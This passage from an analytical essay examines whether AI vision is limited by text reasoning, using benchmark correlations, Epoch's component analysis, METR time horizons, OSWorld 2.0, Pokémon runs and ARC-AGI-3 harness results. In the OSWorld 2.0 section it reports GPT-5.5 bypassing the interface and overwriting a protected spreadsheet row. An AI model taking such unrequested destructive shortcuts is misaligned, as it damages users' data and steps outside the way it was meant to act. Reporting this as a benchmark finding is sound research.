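A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. With n models, and d for the difference between a model's positions on the two tests:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five models finish in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a written test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a visual one. Four models differ by one place between the tests, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

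Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated this correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 for those from the same category. (Epoch's description of its method mentions 15 benchmarks and gives the two category figures in the opposite order, probably by mistake.) Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common, which is about 53% for a correlation of 0.73.

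One would expect this from a strong general ability, but it is weak evidence about vision. Epoch's categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figure of 0.68 does not compare text with vision. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have shared as few as five models. Two random rankings of five models would correlate at 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen.

Release dates are a bigger problem. One of Epoch's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart would rank in a similar order on almost any test. As an invented example, suppose that scores on a written test and a visual test each have a correlation of 0.85 with release date, and are otherwise unrelated. The expected correlation between them is:

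0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

That is almost all of Epoch's median. Release dates could actually account for much less, but the published median doesn't show how much comes from dates and how much from a shared ability. A better test would compare models released within a few months of one another, although it would have fewer models to compare and smaller differences between them.

### The second component

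Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores on all the benchmarks that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If one ability explained the differences in scores, the first component would account for most of the variation and the others would look like noise.

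Just after the release of Gemini 3, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest.

Twelve benchmarks accounted for 80% of the weight in this component. The top three were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), Aider polyglot (coding) and a set of competition mathematics problems. None of the twelve was among the screen, video and diagram tests that stand out in the second component. Epoch's "general capability" therefore seems to be largely skill at science, maths and code.

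The second component was only borderline significant, meaning it was barely larger than the components that appear in random data of the same shape. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carries out tasks as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Carries out tasks on a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
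| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

OSWorld, a visual test, is at the opposite end of this component from VideoMME and VPCT, which are also visual, and an extremely hard written test is on the same side as those two. Under the separate-bottleneck view, the visual tests would instead be at one end and the written tests at the other. This pattern suggests that vision is not a single skill. A model can be relatively good at using a screen and relatively poor at following a video, perhaps because using a screen also requires planning and persistence.

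A visual task that is hard for models can look simple to people, as in the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT). Each of its 100 problems is a diagram of a ball, several ramps and three buckets, and the model has to predict which bucket the ball will fall into. According to Epoch AI's *VPCT*, three volunteers each scored 100%. A model could fail by misjudging the angle of a ramp or by predicting the wrong path, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

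The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI therefore called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, so the component may reflect the company's commercial priorities more than any basic division between abilities.

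Later results suggest that such a profile can change. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general index would predict, but their weakness in maths had shrunk to within one point of the general index for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as expected of a model with a general index of 160. An equivalent index for visual tests would bear more directly on the text-ceiling view than the general index does.

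Missing data makes all these components less certain. Few models have scores on every test, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the five nearest neighbours. If a missing vision score is estimated from models with similar results on other tests, the method assumes part of what the analysis is meant to test. This would tend to make the general component look larger and hide models with unusual combinations of strengths.

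### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want all of them.

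AlphaGo played go better than any person but could do nothing else, as we would expect if abilities improve separately. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next token, beat specialized systems at many different language tasks, which fits better with abilities improving together.

The text-ceiling view is a stricter version of the deep explanation. It requires that the underlying ability be text reasoning and that improvements in it carry over to images. The deep explanation could also hold if text and images both helped train the underlying ability. The separate-bottleneck view fits more naturally with the contingent explanation, but even if that explanation is right, a company could remove the bottleneck by paying for visual data.

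Text and vision scores can rise together whether or not progress in one ability helps the other, so benchmark scores alone can't show whether the two are linked. Suppose each company has one team working on text and another on vision, and neither team's work helps the other. Companies that give both teams more money will still tend to score higher on both. To find out whether the abilities are linked, a researcher has to improve one and leave the other alone. The geometry experiments did this by training models only on text. The training helped modestly with diagrams, which suggests that the two abilities are partly linked.

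Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence. If improving one general ability were enough, they would have little reason to build separate training environments for different industries. But those environments might also improve performance on tasks they were not designed for, so the spending could also fit a deep world.

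It is hard to test whether benchmarks that measure something unusual follow the general trend, because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data and so can't tell what is unusual for it. The famous exceptions are also not a fair sample, because tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention than tests on which they do well.

The distinction matters to forecasters even if general scores keep rising. Epoch AI expects that in a contingent world, where developers have to improve each ability separately, broad progress would continue only while they can afford to do so. Predicting vision scores from text scores would then require predicting how much developers will invest in vision.

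### Four skills instead of one

A single score per test-taker can't capture how people compare with many models, because people are ahead on one kind of test and behind on another. People find VPCT and the ARC puzzles easy but do badly on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from other fields score about 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model in the data scores 94.6%.

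A statistical model from September 2026 deals with this by extending Epoch's index to four skills. It treats nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI systems. Each test-taker has four skill levels, and each benchmark has a weight for each skill. If g is the score expected from guessing and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(weighted sum of the four skills − difficulty)

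The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most and on the other axes least, rather than choosing the skills in advance. The comparisons below with people come from six of the ten runs, which agreed with one another.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average humans and near skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
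| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology tests, GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Reaching skilled generalists in late August 2026 | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Below people, but no recent models tested | None |

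None of the four axes is vision. VPCT is grouped with the ARC puzzles, which a model can receive as rows of numbers instead of pictures. This grouping could mean that VPCT is hard mainly because it requires reasoning about an unfamiliar situation. It could also result from including people, since all three benchmarks on that axis are easy for people and have been hard for models. The axis may partly measure that difference, whatever causes it.

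The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did, which counts against the idea that one ability explains all the scores. Part of the improvement probably comes from the human scores, which a single scale cannot fit, so it is less clear how much the extra skills help when comparing only AI models.

### How far to trust the forecasts

The data cover only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs at first produced two different sets of axes. The developers had to add two assumptions before every run produced the same set. The first is that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, and committees at least as good as their members. The second, weaker assumption is that each new release in a model family improves on the last.

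Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models are still below average humans on Fluid Intelligence but will soon pass every human group on Agentic Capabilities. The two solutions therefore differ on whether AI has already reached the average person on the axis that includes VPCT.

The data also include no scores for domain experts or top performers on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define Fluid Intelligence. Their positions on that axis must come from other tests and from the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists. So the forecast that models will match domain experts by spring 2027 depends on a human level that nobody has measured directly. The agentic comparison has a similar weakness because its three defining benchmarks have no human scores.

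The forecasts extend the recent 18-month trend in a straight line. Their 95% ranges run several years past the central dates, and much further for the agentic axis. The forecasts reasonably summarize a trend in a mixed collection of puzzles, but they do not predict when models will see as well as people.

### Can one skill make up for another?

The formula above adds the skills together, so a strong skill can compensate for a weak one. The developers also tried a version that multiplies together a separate curve for each skill, so a test-taker needs all of them. This version resembles the product rule for reading and reasoning in the first section and is closer to a strict bottleneck.

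The versions differ most for lopsided models. Take a test that depends equally on two skills, ignore guessing, and set the difficulty to zero. A model with both skills at 0 scores 50% under the additive version, S(0), and 25% under the multiplicative one, S(0) × S(0). A model with one skill at +4 and the other at −4 still scores 50% under the additive version. Under the multiplicative version, it scores:

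S(4) × S(−4) ≈ 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 2%

The multiplicative version failed to converge, meaning its runs did not settle on a stable answer. An intermediate version converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results are only weak evidence against a strict bottleneck. The multiplicative version's failure shows that the calculation did not work with these data, but it produced no predictions to test. Because only 6% of the scores were available, even the simpler formula needed extra assumptions.

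The intermediate version's worse predictions are a little more informative, but the kind of data may explain them. The analysis used each model's total benchmark score instead of its answers to individual questions, and a sum can fit such totals well even if every question has a strict requirement.

The most useful test cases, models with very uneven abilities, are probably also missing from the data. Evaluators have little reason to run a visual benchmark on a model that reasons very well but cannot take images, so its score of zero is never recorded. The remaining models mostly have some ability in every area, and it is hardest to tell from such models whether abilities add or multiply.

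### High-ranking models that take no images

Some models that accept only text rank near the top of general indices. One is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It scored 51 on version 4.1 of a widely used index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). That put it first among models with downloadable weights, ahead of MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44 and Kimi K2.6 at 43. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which accepts images, scored 46 on the same version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranked GLM-5.2 third among all models then available.

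GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than its predecessor, GLM-5.1, with the same number of parameters and no reported addition of vision. It gained 16 points on both research-level physics and tasks done in a text terminal. But it also used 43,000 output tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1, and could take in five times as much text at once. Longer reasoning and the larger context may explain some of the improvement.

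Its results in web design are more surprising. In *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on a leaderboard for building the visible part of websites. Willison had assumed that a model would need image input to be truly great at this. But the code for a web page specifies what will appear on screen, so a model can learn from text which code tends to produce good pages. This agrees with earlier evidence that language models learn useful expectations about visual material from text alone.

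GLM-5.2 still cannot view the pages it generates. When Willison asked it to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle, the result was excellent. Its opossum on an electric scooter was barely recognizable and much worse than GLM-5.1's. Two drawings are only anecdotal evidence, but a model that could view its output would have had a chance to correct the opossum.

These cases show that a model can become very good at written reasoning and coding without taking in images, which counts against the idea that every high-level ability requires visual input. They don't support the claim that text ability limits vision, because GLM-5.2 has no vision to measure. Z.ai develops its vision models as a separate family, which could be because vision needs its own work or because many customers don't need it.

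### What the general indices count

Using a general index for this argument is circular. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis describes its index as "primarily text-based" and says it tests visual reasoning separately. A text-only model can therefore rank high largely because the index mostly measures text.

The rules of version 5.0.1 also limit the cost of not being able to see. A set of difficult exam questions called HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the index, and 272 of its 1,000 questions include an image. A text-only model gets just the words of those questions, but its answers still count. Failing all 272 would cost it at most:

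10 × 272 / 1,000 ≈ 2.7 index points

Another 5% comes from GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents with tables and charts. Models that accept images receive pictures of the pages and the extracted text, while the rest receive only the text. In the largest office-work test, worth 15%, models with vision can also open image files. Vision can therefore raise a model's score on several tests, but a model without it loses far less than it would in many real jobs.

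GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is another text-only model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* lists its score as 32 on the current index, compared with a median of 23 for open models of similar size. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists a score of 28 for GLM-5.3-Flash, a related model that accepts images. The models differ in many ways besides vision, and the Flash model costs far less to use, so the four-point gap doesn't show that adding image input harmed performance. The index has changed since GLM-5.2 scored 51, so GLM-5.3's 32 doesn't represent a decline. Raschka (2026) also cautions in *aa intelligence index* that the index doesn't fully assess multimodal ability.

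Rankings on a separate visual test make a fairer comparison. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on the general index and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page listed scores on MMMU-Pro, a test of image-based questions from 30 academic subjects. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 89% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 88%, while Claude Fable 5.2 was not in the top three. But with 1,730 questions, the standard error on a score of 89% is about 0.75 points, so the differences are too small to establish a reliable order.

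Claude ranked first on the same benchmark in another evaluator's table, Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), dated 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.64% and Claude Opus 5 scored 89.88%, with the top nine models within about 2.5 points of one another. Any visual weakness that was part of "Claudiness" in earlier models was not apparent on this test, although VideoMME and VPCT might give a different result.

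Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.08% in the same table, 1.56 points below Claude Fable 5.1, at less than a tenth of the price per token. MMMU-Pro may have become too easy to separate these models, which is at least as likely as cheap models now having almost the same vision ability as the most expensive ones. When the leading models all score about the same on a test, its rank correlation with any other test will be low even if the underlying abilities are closely related. Nearly saturated benchmarks therefore tend to hide the agreement between text and vision, whereas old benchmarks that include models from many years tend to exaggerate it.

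## Operating computers and playing games from the screen

Most of the tests so far require a single answer. A model that operates a computer has to read the screen, act, and read the screen again, perhaps hundreds of times, so small weaknesses in vision, memory, or planning can cause errors at many steps. In early 2025, models were far worse at this work than at written work, but they have improved very quickly since. Poor vision explains less of the gap than the early evidence suggested, and failures of memory explain much of the rest.

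### The gap that METR measured

METR, a research organization that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original tasks were nearly all in software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics, coding and computer use.

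The method fits a curve to human task times and model scores. If a task takes a person t minutes and the model's horizon is h minutes, the curve amounts to:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

The model succeeds half the time when t equals h. The exponent k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Where METR had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it could estimate k from them. For OSWorld, the main test of computer use, it had only overall scores, so it used the average k from its software tasks, which works out to about 0.87. With that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

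In software, mathematics and science, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Their horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, whereas self-driving improved much more slowly. A 50-fold gap is easy to convert into a delay if the horizon doubles every four months:

delay = log₂(50) × 4 months ≈ 5.6 × 4 ≈ 23 months

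A 40-fold gap would take 21 months to make up and a 100-fold gap would take 27, in line with METR's estimate of about two years. The assumed growth rate matters more than the exact size of the gap. At METR's longer-trend rate of one doubling every seven months, a 50-fold gap would take about 40 months.

If ability in computer use and written work grew at the same rate, computer use would always be 23 months behind. This doesn't exactly fit either view. Something holds computer use back, as the separate-bottleneck view requires, but it causes a roughly constant delay instead of stopping progress. Better reasoning may improve both kinds of work, or developers may simply have invested in both.

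The estimate is also noisy. OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the comparison, and without results for individual tasks METR could not check whether longer tasks were harder for models. That relationship does not hold for some visual tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taken literally, these scores would imply a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, so a test that depends on vision evidently does not always produce a short horizon. METR decided for this reason that the measure did not suit video.

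### Misclicks, and web pages supplied as text

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 369 tasks on a real computer desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet, changing a setting or moving information between programs. The best model completed 12.24% of the tasks. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36%, with a median time of 112 seconds per task.

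More than 75% of the 550 failed attempts examined included inaccurate mouse clicks. Models often wrote down a correct plan and then clicked in the wrong place. METR suggested this might explain the short horizon.

However, the 75% figure shows how many failures included a misclick, not how many the misclick caused. GPT-4V completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots. If accurate clicking alone would have rescued three-quarters of its failures, its score would have risen to:

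5.26 + 0.75 × 94.74 ≈ 76%

That is higher than the human score, which seems very unlikely for a model of that period. Another experiment by Xie and colleagues produced a more believable figure. They gave some models the computer's accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, fields and other items on the screen, with the exact position of each.

| Model | Screenshot only | Text list only | Both |
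|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V where there are screenshots) | 5.26% | 12.24% | 12.17% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.36% | 11.21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.40% | 4.81% | 5.10% |

The list more than doubled the scores of the two OpenAI models, so poor vision was a serious handicap for them. But even when given the coordinates, GPT-4o failed almost nine tasks in ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better with the list than without it.

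The list leaves out what pictures on the screen show, and it can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which makes the relevant item hard to find. Better vision might therefore have helped somewhat more than the table implies. But the harness also limited the models to 15 steps and to their three most recent observations and actions, which gave them other reasons to fail.

Results on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of everyday websites, support the same conclusion. The models that METR compared on WebArena received each page's underlying structure as text, yet their time horizon was about as short as on OSWorld, so misclicks on a screenshot can't explain it. The models probably lacked practice at working through an interface step by step, a skill they don't learn directly from ordinary text or photographs.

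But the WebArena result is less precise than it looks. When Xie and colleagues timed people on 100 WebArena tasks, the median time was 35 seconds. A model that fails half of such tasks gets a horizon of about half a minute, even if it would fail no more often on tasks ten times as long.

### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

Scores on OSWorld rose quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the leading system had reached 42.5% and predicted a score above 85% by the end of the year. That forecast appears to have been somewhat early. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of the benchmark, above the 72.36% that people scored on the original.

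The XLANG Lab and its collaborators gave that figure in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) but argued that it exaggerates what models can do. Most OSWorld tasks involve one or two programs and take a person about two minutes, whereas the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the model must file an expenses claim by reading a policy document, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and retrieving employee details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

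Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. The benchmark reports a partial score, which is the average credit per task, and a completion score, which counts only tasks that earn full credit. The table shows the main results with up to 500 steps per task.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
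| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

The partial score is a poor measure of how reliable a model is at each step. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete about one task in 11 million. But it completes one in five, so it must do very well on some tasks and badly on others. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but finishes fewer tasks, and finishing matters more to someone who needs the claim filed.

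Applying METR's formula to OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 gives a rough test of METR's 2025 trend. The calculation below treats every task as having the median length and uses METR's assumed exponent. For OSWorld, it divides the human time by the human success rate, as METR does, which raises the time from 112 seconds to about 2.6 minutes.

| System and benchmark | Human time | Success | Implied horizon |
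|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system in 2025, OSWorld | 2.6 minutes | 42.5% | 1.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld-Verified | 2.6 minutes | 83.5% | 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours | 20.6% | 20 minutes |

The two estimates for Opus 4.8 are surprisingly close given how different the benchmarks are. They imply a little over three doublings in little more than a year, roughly the growth METR had found. Software horizons had meanwhile reached about 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements beyond that point as unreliable. Sixteen hours is 48 times 20 minutes, so the gap may have stayed near 50-fold.

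This agreement could easily be luck. With half the assumed exponent, the OSWorld-Verified score would imply a horizon of 1.8 hours instead of 17 minutes. The curve also fits the new benchmark badly. It predicts that Opus 4.7 would complete about 38% of 30-minute tasks, but the model completed no more than 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. Still, the calculation suggests that a model could reach a human-level score on OSWorld while its computer use lagged behind its written work.

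Later results on OSWorld 2.0 need careful comparison because researchers have changed the test conditions. *RSIAgent* (2026) used only the 82 tasks that can run offline, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let the model run shell commands through a separate tool as well as control the screen. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI called its model the world's best at computer use, but this is a developer's claim about its own product, and Astra came too late for the table's comparison.

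### What produced the gains

Nobody has run a controlled experiment that separates the effects of better vision, better reasoning, and training on computer tasks. But changes in how models fail provide some evidence.

Models have clearly become better at clicking. Misclicks appeared in most of the failures that Xie and colleagues examined in 2024, but according to the 2026 analysis, basic screen control is no longer the main reason the leading models fail. Targeted work probably explains some of the improvement. METR reports that some entries on the OSWorld leaderboard used an extra model of about 7 billion parameters just to locate items on the screen. A small specialized model could therefore supply an ability that a much larger language model lacked, as the separate-bottleneck view would predict.

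Training on similar tasks is another likely cause. Software can check whether a file has changed or a form has gone through, so developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning. METR warned that this makes benchmarks easier to improve on than real work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that specialized agents have saturated the simpler, single-app tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark for phones.

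Models can also complete some computer tasks without using the screen. For example, a model can write a short program to rename 200 files without seeing any of them. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on such methods and about the same on the visible interface. Some of the progress in "computer use" is therefore progress in coding, which an advocate of the text-ceiling view could fairly cite as evidence.

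This substitution works less well when the interface shows information that the underlying file does not contain. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row because it bypassed the screen and edited the workbook's code directly. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but it missed an approval that arrived as a message because it did not keep track of everything on the screen.

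Most of the remaining failures in *OSWorld 2.0* involve finding, remembering or updating information. Models fail to follow an instruction about the file format, keep applying a rule after a message has replaced it, or submit a form without asking for missing evidence. They also spend less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes. Better visual perception would not fix most of these problems, and better performance on short written problems might not either.

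Seeing still matters for some tasks. Given an engineering drawing, models read the dimensions and built a plausible support bracket, but they got the geometry wrong because they lost track of which dimension belonged to which part. This resembles the integration errors in the geometry tests. In a booking task, a model correctly read the screen and decided to click the close button on a moving pop-up, but its timing failed because the button had moved by the time the click arrived.

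The strongest evidence for a separate bottleneck comes from tasks that people find easy. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for models and 44.4% were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to moving interfaces and to work that needs visual checking, such as editing a video. But those percentages are one-ninth and four-ninths, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks.

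The harness can also matter as much as a new model. Letting Opus 4.7 send several actions at once raised its completion score from 13.9% to 18.2%. Upgrading to Opus 4.8 with the same harness added another 2.4 points. With 108 tasks, each score has a standard error of almost 4 points, so neither gain is very certain.

### Pokémon with and without map data

Pokémon games take a person dozens of hours of exploring a large world, collecting creatures and winning battles. They are a useful test of long-term play because most of them wait for the player's next move, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage. Unfortunately, the well-known runs differ in what the models received.

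| Model | Game | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Screen, text taken from the game's memory, navigation tool | Reached the area of the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Screen and data from the game's memory | Finished, including the hidden final boss |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | Screen only | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screen only | Finished |

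A harness that reads the game's memory can give the model the player's exact position and the location of walls. This resembles the two-stage test in earlier sections, except that a perfectly accurate description replaces the model's own reading of the screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had this help and still made slow progress, so it must have had problems besides vision.

Claude also had trouble with vision. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, calls the models' vision of the game "Really Bad." It also considers adding a second copy of Claude whose only job would be to give directions from a map of explored areas. That would have helped with memory and planning too, because a player who can't remember which tunnels are dead ends will keep going back to them. As mentioned in the first section, Trenton Bricken thought memory was the main cause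 of Claude's difficulties.

Gemini and GPT models finished whole games in 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game on a livestream run by an independent software engineer. It also quoted a Google employee who acknowledged that Gemini's harness differed from its rivals'. GPT-5 then finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. The step counts alone don't show whether GPT-5 had better perception, planning or memory.

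Gemini 3 Pro got stuck in a loop in the eighth gym of Pokémon Crystal because the data from the game's memory did not include boulders that had fallen. It escaped by finding the boulders on the screen, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Vision is usually the limitation, but here it was the text description, and the model could not have worked out where the boulders were by reasoning about the incomplete data.

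By 2026, the best models no longer needed the text. Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed using only vision, whereas earlier Claude models had needed a complex harness. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* notes that Anthropic published no harness code, step count, cost or number of attempts. The claim is more believable because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same achievement for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose run was streamed publicly.

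This is a large change from VideoGameBench, an academic test in which models receive raw screenshots and press buttons in real time. The best frontier models completed 0.48% of its games. But the comparison overstates how much vision has improved, because a game that keeps running while the model computes its next move is much harder than one that pauses.

Familiarity may explain much of the success with FireRed. People have written detailed walkthroughs of the older Pokémon games, and a model that has learned them can recall the route before seeing the map. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu described a seven-hour run of 2,000 decisions, meant partly to check this, and concluded that Fable 5 remembered walkthroughs of Sapphire's region as completely as those of FireRed's.

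With such knowledge, a model needs to see less. If it remembers that the exit is at the north end of a cave, it can recover from misreading several squares along the way. The vision-only runs therefore show that the models can read these screens well enough to follow a plan they already know, but they are weaker evidence of how well the models could work out a plan from the screen.

### ARC-AGI-3: a visual game that models receive as text

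The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC puzzles described earlier, introduced a set of small original games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The games come without instructions or a walkthrough, so the player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves between turns.

Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The foundation had ten members of the public try each candidate game and considered only games that at least two of them finished. People "solve 100%" of the games only in this sense, and a typical person does not score 100%.

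The score rewards efficiency. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions a typical successful person needed with the number the model used:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level. Scores are capped for models that beat the baseline, and later levels count for more. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

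A person sees a visual game, but the models receive it as text. After each action, the official harness returns the frame as characters that stand for the colours of the cells. The low scores therefore don't reflect a failure of vision in the ordinary sense, and a high score is not evidence that a model can interpret images.

A text grid could still cause a different perception problem by breaking up shapes, as the ARC number grids do. The foundation argues that neither this problem nor the interface format was the limiting factor. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University.

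That result shows the model could get the necessary information from the text. However, the Duke harness let the model write code to search and transform its record of past frames, and the code may have found patterns that the model missed when it read the grid directly. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation's conclusion is plausible, but two games don't establish it for the whole set.

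Memory had a much clearer effect. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found two problems with the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold no more than:

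175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42 frames

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model was the same, and it still received the games as text.

GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger effect in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on unpublished games. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

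| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the adapter is far ahead at every level. The model and the games stayed the same, and ARC Prize describes no difference in how the frames reach the model, so modality can't explain the gap. The gap appears to come from context management, meaning what the harness keeps from earlier turns.

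The last row is surprising because a model with reasoning turned off should have little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction may explain most of the difference there, or the model may have reasoned in its visible replies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this setting beat maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

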